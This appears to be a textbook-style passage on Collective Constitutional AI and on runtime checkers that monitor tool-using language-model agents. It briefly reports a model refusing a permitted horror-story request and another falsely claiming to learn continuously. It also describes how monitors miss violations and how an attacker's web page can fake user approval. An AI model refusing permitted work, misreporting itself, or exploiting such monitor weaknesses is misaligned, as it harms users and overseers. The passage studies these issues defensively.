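The voting rules for policies require each person's rewards and a model of the environment that a computer can work through. Designers of language models have neither, because the possible outputs are all the texts the model could write, and people can usually state their wishes only in general terms, such as that it should be respectful. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, then trained a language model on the rules that won broad support. The project grew out of CIP's Alignment Assemblies, which explored how society's input could shape AI.

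### How a written principle becomes a reward

Anthropic introduced the training method in *Constitutional AI* (2022). People compare answers for helpfulness, as in ordinary preference training, but a model compares them for harmlessness, using a list of written principles called a constitution.

Training begins with prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. The model answers, criticises its answer in the light of a randomly drawn principle, and rewrites it. Developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. Reinforcement learning follows:

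1. The model writes two answers, A and B, to the same prompt.
2. A feedback model receives the conversation, both answers and one randomly drawn principle, and has to choose between A and B.
3. The probabilities it assigns to the two choices, rescaled to add up to 1, become the label for the pair.
4. A preference model learns from these labels, together with people's judgements of helpfulness, to give any answer a score.
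5. The score becomes the reward.

The 2022 experiments used 16 principles, 182,831 comparisons labelled by the feedback model and 135,296 labelled by people.

Suppose the feedback model gives answer A a 0.9 probability of being the better one under a principle about friendliness and 0.3 under one about honesty. If training draws both principles equally often, the average label is 0.6, and the preference model learns to score A slightly higher than the alternative, even though it is less honest. In defeasible logic, somebody would have to rank the two rules. Here nobody chooses the trade-off directly, and it depends on how confident the feedback model is under each principle. It also depends on how often each principle is listed, since a principle listed twice gets twice the weight.

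### Who took part

For the experiment described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a survey company recruited 1,002 US adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and geography. It could not match them by race because its tools did not track race.

Participants also had to have discussed generative AI with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. In pilot runs without this filter, people submitted confused or off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But the filter required much more than having heard of ChatGPT, and it excluded people who had paid no attention to AI but would still be affected by it.

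The participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied 21 starting statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. Participants had to vote 30 times before they could add a statement, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

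CIP moderated the statements alone, using criteria set in advance. It removed duplicates, hateful or unintelligible statements, and requests that training on principles could not fulfil, such as that the AI should report illegal activity. This left 275 statements. Each participant cast fewer than 40 votes, and so voted on at most about one in seven of them.

### From votes to principles

Huang and colleagues selected statements by Polis's group-aware consensus instead of a simple majority, to keep a large group from outvoting a smaller one. An algorithm sorts participants into groups by their voting patterns, estimates the probability that a member of each group agrees with a statement, and multiplies these probabilities to get the statement's score. The algorithm found two groups, the larger with almost two thirds of the participants. The lowest score among the chosen statements was 0.723.

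| Invented statement | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Overall agreement | Score | Included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 70% | 86% | 0.67 | No |
| Y | 85% | 86% | 85% | 0.73 | Yes |

X has slightly more support overall but fails because the smaller group is less convinced. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the collective process still amounts to a kind of majority rule. The objection is fair for minorities that the algorithm does not detect. If 5 per cent of people in each group strongly oppose a statement that everybody else supports, the statement still scores about 0.90 and passes easily.

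The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement that 86 per cent of every group supports scores 0.74 with two groups and 0.64 with three.

Anthropic's constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so Huang and colleagues ranked the public's statements by public opinion and took the highest-scoring ones until they also had 95. They wanted the two lists to be comparable, and feared that a very different list might not work with the existing training method.

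The method left out divisive questions. For example, one statement put the common good above individual preferences, and another put individual liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups, so the constitution does not say which should take priority. The voting rules for policies would have had to settle this.

The researchers then merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for the feedback model. This produced 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's constitution. About half the concepts appeared in both. The public list emphasised objectivity and accessibility more, and it more often encouraged good behaviour than discouraged bad behaviour.

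Constitutional AI turns every rule into a preference between answers, including rules that participants may have meant as absolute. For example, "AI should not lie" is a prohibition, but its reworded form, "choose the response that is as truthful as possible", only ranks two answers. If both answers contain lies, both break the original rule, but training still rewards the one with the smaller lie.

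### The public's model and the company's

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's. They kept everything else the same, including the pre-training data, the human judgements of helpfulness, the prompts and the random seeds, so any difference between the models should come from the constitutions. They also included Claude Instant 1.2, a released Anthropic model, for reference.

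| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions (MMLU), correct | 72.3% | 72.4% | 73.2% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), correct | 85.6% | 85.2% | 86.4% |
| Helpfulness, Elo score | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 | 0 |
| Harmlessness, Elo score | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 | 0 |

The Elo scores are based on 500 comparisons for each pair of models, in which people talked to both models at once and chose the better answer. A 22-point lead means winning about 53 per cent of comparisons. The paper describes the harmlessness result as only just statistically significant. Anthropic's earlier blog post, *Collective Constitutional AI*, reported no significant difference in either score.

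The clearest difference was in social bias. The BBQ test measures whether a model falls back on stereotypes when the information given is not enough to answer a question. The public model was less biased than the company's on all nine dimensions, and the improvement was especially large on disability, which the public constitution mentions by name. Anthropic describes the overall difference as clear but small.

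Another test compared the models' answers to opinion poll questions with those of Americans with different political views. The public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model declined more often to give an opinion. The public apparently wanted a chatbot that kept out of politics rather than one that shared the public's political views.

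Individual answers show the effect of particular principles. One public principle favours the least scary response, and the public model refused a user's request for a very scary story about death, while the company's model wrote one. Participants who agreed that an AI should not be scary may not have considered users who want horror stories. Another public principle favours signs of learning from mistakes. When asked whether it could learn new things, the public model answered that it learns continuously and becomes smarter with more data. The company's model correctly replied that new conversations do not change what it knows. The principle about learning led to a false statement, although several other public principles favour truthful answers. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model.

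The researchers also used the same prompts to train both models, which Anthropic calls "likely a mistake". A principle affects training only if some prompts produce two answers that differ on it. For example, a principle about disability has little effect if few prompts produce two answers that differ in how they treat disabled people.

### What testing can and cannot establish

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that none of these tests measures how closely the model follows its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet studied how closely such a model follows a specific principle.

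A model checker also could not do it the way Storm checked the drone. To build an MDP of a conversation, a designer would need a state for every possible text so far. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about 10^470 texts of 100 pieces. The designer would also need the probabilities of users' replies, which nobody knows, and a label for each text to mark whether it is, for example, respectful.

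The alternative is to test a sample of conversations. If testers find no violations of a principle in 500 random conversations, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 0.6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. For a chatbot that has a million conversations a day, that would be about 6,000 violations a day. This limit holds only if the sample resembles real use and the testers recognise every violation. Users who try to provoke a violation will not resemble a random sample.

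### Later work on public constitutions

OpenAI also funded similar experiments in its Democratic Inputs to AI programme. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, concludes that such efforts "do not seem to have been meaningfully adopted" and that companies have no strong incentive to give up control of their models.

Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026), in *Living constitutions*, argue that national language models offer a better opportunity, because a public programme has a democratic mandate that a company lacks. Using Denmark as their example, they propose a constitution that the public continually revises, with each provision marked in one of three ways:

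- A settled provision has no material objection.
- A contested provision records a main version and one or more minority versions, because people from different social positions still disagree after informed discussion.
- An underdetermined provision deliberately leaves the matter open, for instance when countries' laws conflict.

The two statements about liberty and the common good could both appear as versions of a contested provision. The record would also show whether the same group kept losing. But a preference model still needs one score for each answer, and Beltoft and colleagues leave open how training should handle a contested provision. The language model could present several views, use the main version by default, or defer to a person.

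In a simulation with artificial participants, the constitution stayed stable even when half the citizens acted in bad faith, as long as three quarters of the deliberating body's members acted in good faith. The result therefore depends heavily on who selects that body.

### Checking an agent's actions

Many language models now act as agents that use software tools to run programs, send messages or make payments. Rules about actions are easier to check than rules about tone, because a payment either went to a given account or did not. A runtime checker can sit between the model and its tools without changing the model, like the rule prover in the Pac-Man agent.

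Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, provide a small language for writing such checks. Each rule has a trigger, one or more conditions, and a response. For example:

- Trigger: the agent is about to transfer money.
- Condition: the recipient is not a verified family member.
- Response: ask the user to approve the transfer.

The program can check rules before an action, after the agent observes the action's result, and when the agent finishes its task. It can stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a prescribed action, or ask the language model to reconsider. The rules' conditions are ordinary computer functions, and checking them took 1 to 3 milliseconds on average, while the agent's whole task took 10 to 25 seconds.

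In a test with risky programming tasks, the agent tried to run code in 422 of 750 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of these attempts, or 79 per cent. Wang and colleagues report a rate of over 90 per cent, which is consistent with these counts if it leaves out two categories in which the agent's code did not contain the flaw the task had asked for. They checked the flagged programs themselves and found 58 harmless, so about one flag in six was unnecessary.

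In a second test, a robot agent received dangerous household instructions, such as pouring water onto a laptop. It completed up to 79 per cent of the tasks in some hazard categories without rules, and none with them. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent. Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from descriptions of the hazards in the test set, so the result is weaker evidence of how the agent would handle hazards that nobody has listed.

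Wang and colleagues also asked OpenAI's o1 model to write the rules, giving it examples from a tenth of the risky cases. In the remaining cases, its rules stopped 87 per cent of the risky programs and 96 per cent of the dangerous household tasks. The paper calls the 96 per cent figure "precision" and also reports a "recall" of 71 per cent. But recall normally means the share of risky cases that a checker stops, so it is unclear what the 71 per cent measures.

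Given a vague rule against pouring liquids with unsafe results, o1 wrongly banned all pouring, including watering a plant. Its rule against deleting critical files covered only files like those in its examples, and its driving rule made the car brake suddenly for any obstacle within five metres. As with the robot arm's ban on the centre cell, a sentence can have several translations into code, and the model chose one without knowing the purpose of the rule.

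### From a policy document to temporal logic

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) automates more of the translation. OpenAI's GPT-4o reads laws and company handbooks, extracts individual policies, and rewrites each as an LTL rule. Further passes split vague rules into checkable ones and merge duplicates, and experts can correct the result. ShieldAgent then groups the rules by the action they concern, so a request to delete data triggers only the rules about deletion.

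When the agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent works out whether each relevant fact is true, for example by searching the agent's history or asking another model. It then checks the rules with model-checking code. However, a broken rule does not automatically block the action. Because GPT-4o may have extracted some rules incorrectly, Chen and colleagues give each rule a learned weight and compare two probabilities, one for taking the action and one for not taking it. The action goes ahead if

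P(action) − P(no action) ≥ ε

where ε is a threshold the user sets, and each probability is proportional to e raised to the total weight of the rules that the option satisfies.

Suppose that deleting data would break one rule, while not deleting it would break none. If the rule has a weight of 2, deleting has a probability of 0.12 and not deleting has a probability of 0.88, a difference of −0.76. If the weight is 0.1, the difference is −0.05. With ε = −0.1, ShieldAgent blocks the deletion in the first case and allows it in the second. The logic establishes whether the rule is broken, but whether ShieldAgent blocks the action also depends on the rule's learned weight.

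Chen and colleagues tested ShieldAgent on recorded runs of web agents, some of which they had manipulated into breaking a policy:

| Checker | Correct verdicts | False alarms on safe runs | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with the whole policy | 73–76% | 7–8% | 6–7 s |
| GPT-4o checking every rule in turn | 82% | 15–18% | 75–80 s |
| ShieldAgent | 90–92% | 4–6% | 31–34 s |

ShieldAgent also identified 90 per cent of the rules that the runs had broken. But when violations are rare, even a low false alarm rate can mean that most alarms are false. If one run in a hundred is unsafe, a false alarm rate of 4.8 per cent produces about 475 false alarms in 10,000 runs and at most 100 correct ones.

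The checker performed less well when it advised a working agent. The share of the agent's completed tasks that complied with the policy rose on all six websites, including from 23 to 51 per cent on the software site GitLab and from 68 to 81 per cent on a map site. But between a fifth and a half of the completed tasks still broke a policy.

### Rules about the order of events

An AgentSpec rule usually concerns one event, but many policies concern sequences of events, such as a requirement to check a customer's identity before opening an account record. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) presents Agent-C, which translates such policies into first-order logic and prevents the model from generating actions that violate the resulting rules. The paper reports 100 per cent conformance and no harm on its benchmarks. The conformance figure covers only the formal rules, so if a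 model mistranslates a policy, the agent can follow the formal rule and still violate the policy.

*PolicyGuide* (2026) instead uses a language model as the verifier. Before each reply, the verifier receives the policy, a graph of the permitted workflow and the whole conversation, and suggests corrections. This can handle policies that are hard to formalise, but there is no proof that the verifier is right. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, calls this trade-off between formal soundness and the ability to handle large systems the central unresolved one in the field.

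Temporal logic alone cannot express some policies. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that assist military staff, and splits each clause of a policy into a spatial, a temporal and a textual part. For example, a rule might require that a secret report stay on one server and that an officer approve any summary before the agent sends it. The spatial part concerns where the report is, the temporal part whether approval came first, and the textual part whether a message is a summary of the report. The report's location is harder to track than it seems, because somebody can move the folder that contains it.

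### One run at a time

A runtime checker evaluates one action or one recorded run, but no single run can satisfy or break a rule that limits a probability, like the drone's. With a thousand logs, a designer can estimate how often the agent broke a rule on past tasks, but the estimate may not hold for new tasks or after a change to the model. Only one of the 38 studies in the survey used a probabilistic model such as an MDP.

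*SoK* (2026), another survey, considers it currently impractical to verify an entire system that contains a language model, and treats runtime checks as a complement to verification. Like a shield, these checks do not change the trained policy. *AgentLTL* (2026) proposes also using checks on recorded runs for training, much as Neufeld used the prover's verdicts to train Pac-Man. The resulting policy would still need testing.

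The checker's verdict also depends on the record. In the money transfer example, the user's son and a new employee might both be called Bob, and the check fails if the function confuses them. An attacker can also cause such errors. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applies temporal-logic monitors to recorded attacks and finds that rules using more context can separate harmful runs from harmless ones more precisely. But those rules depend on content an attacker may be able to write, such as a web page that falsely states the user has approved a purchase.

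Organisations that buy their models may have no better option than a separate checker that applies the rules. Kekatos and colleagues point out that military staff cannot retrain a model they have bought, and that the supplier updates it on its own schedule. The rules and the checker can stay in place after an update, but the model's policy is new, so the old model's record of following the rules is weak evidence that the new one will.
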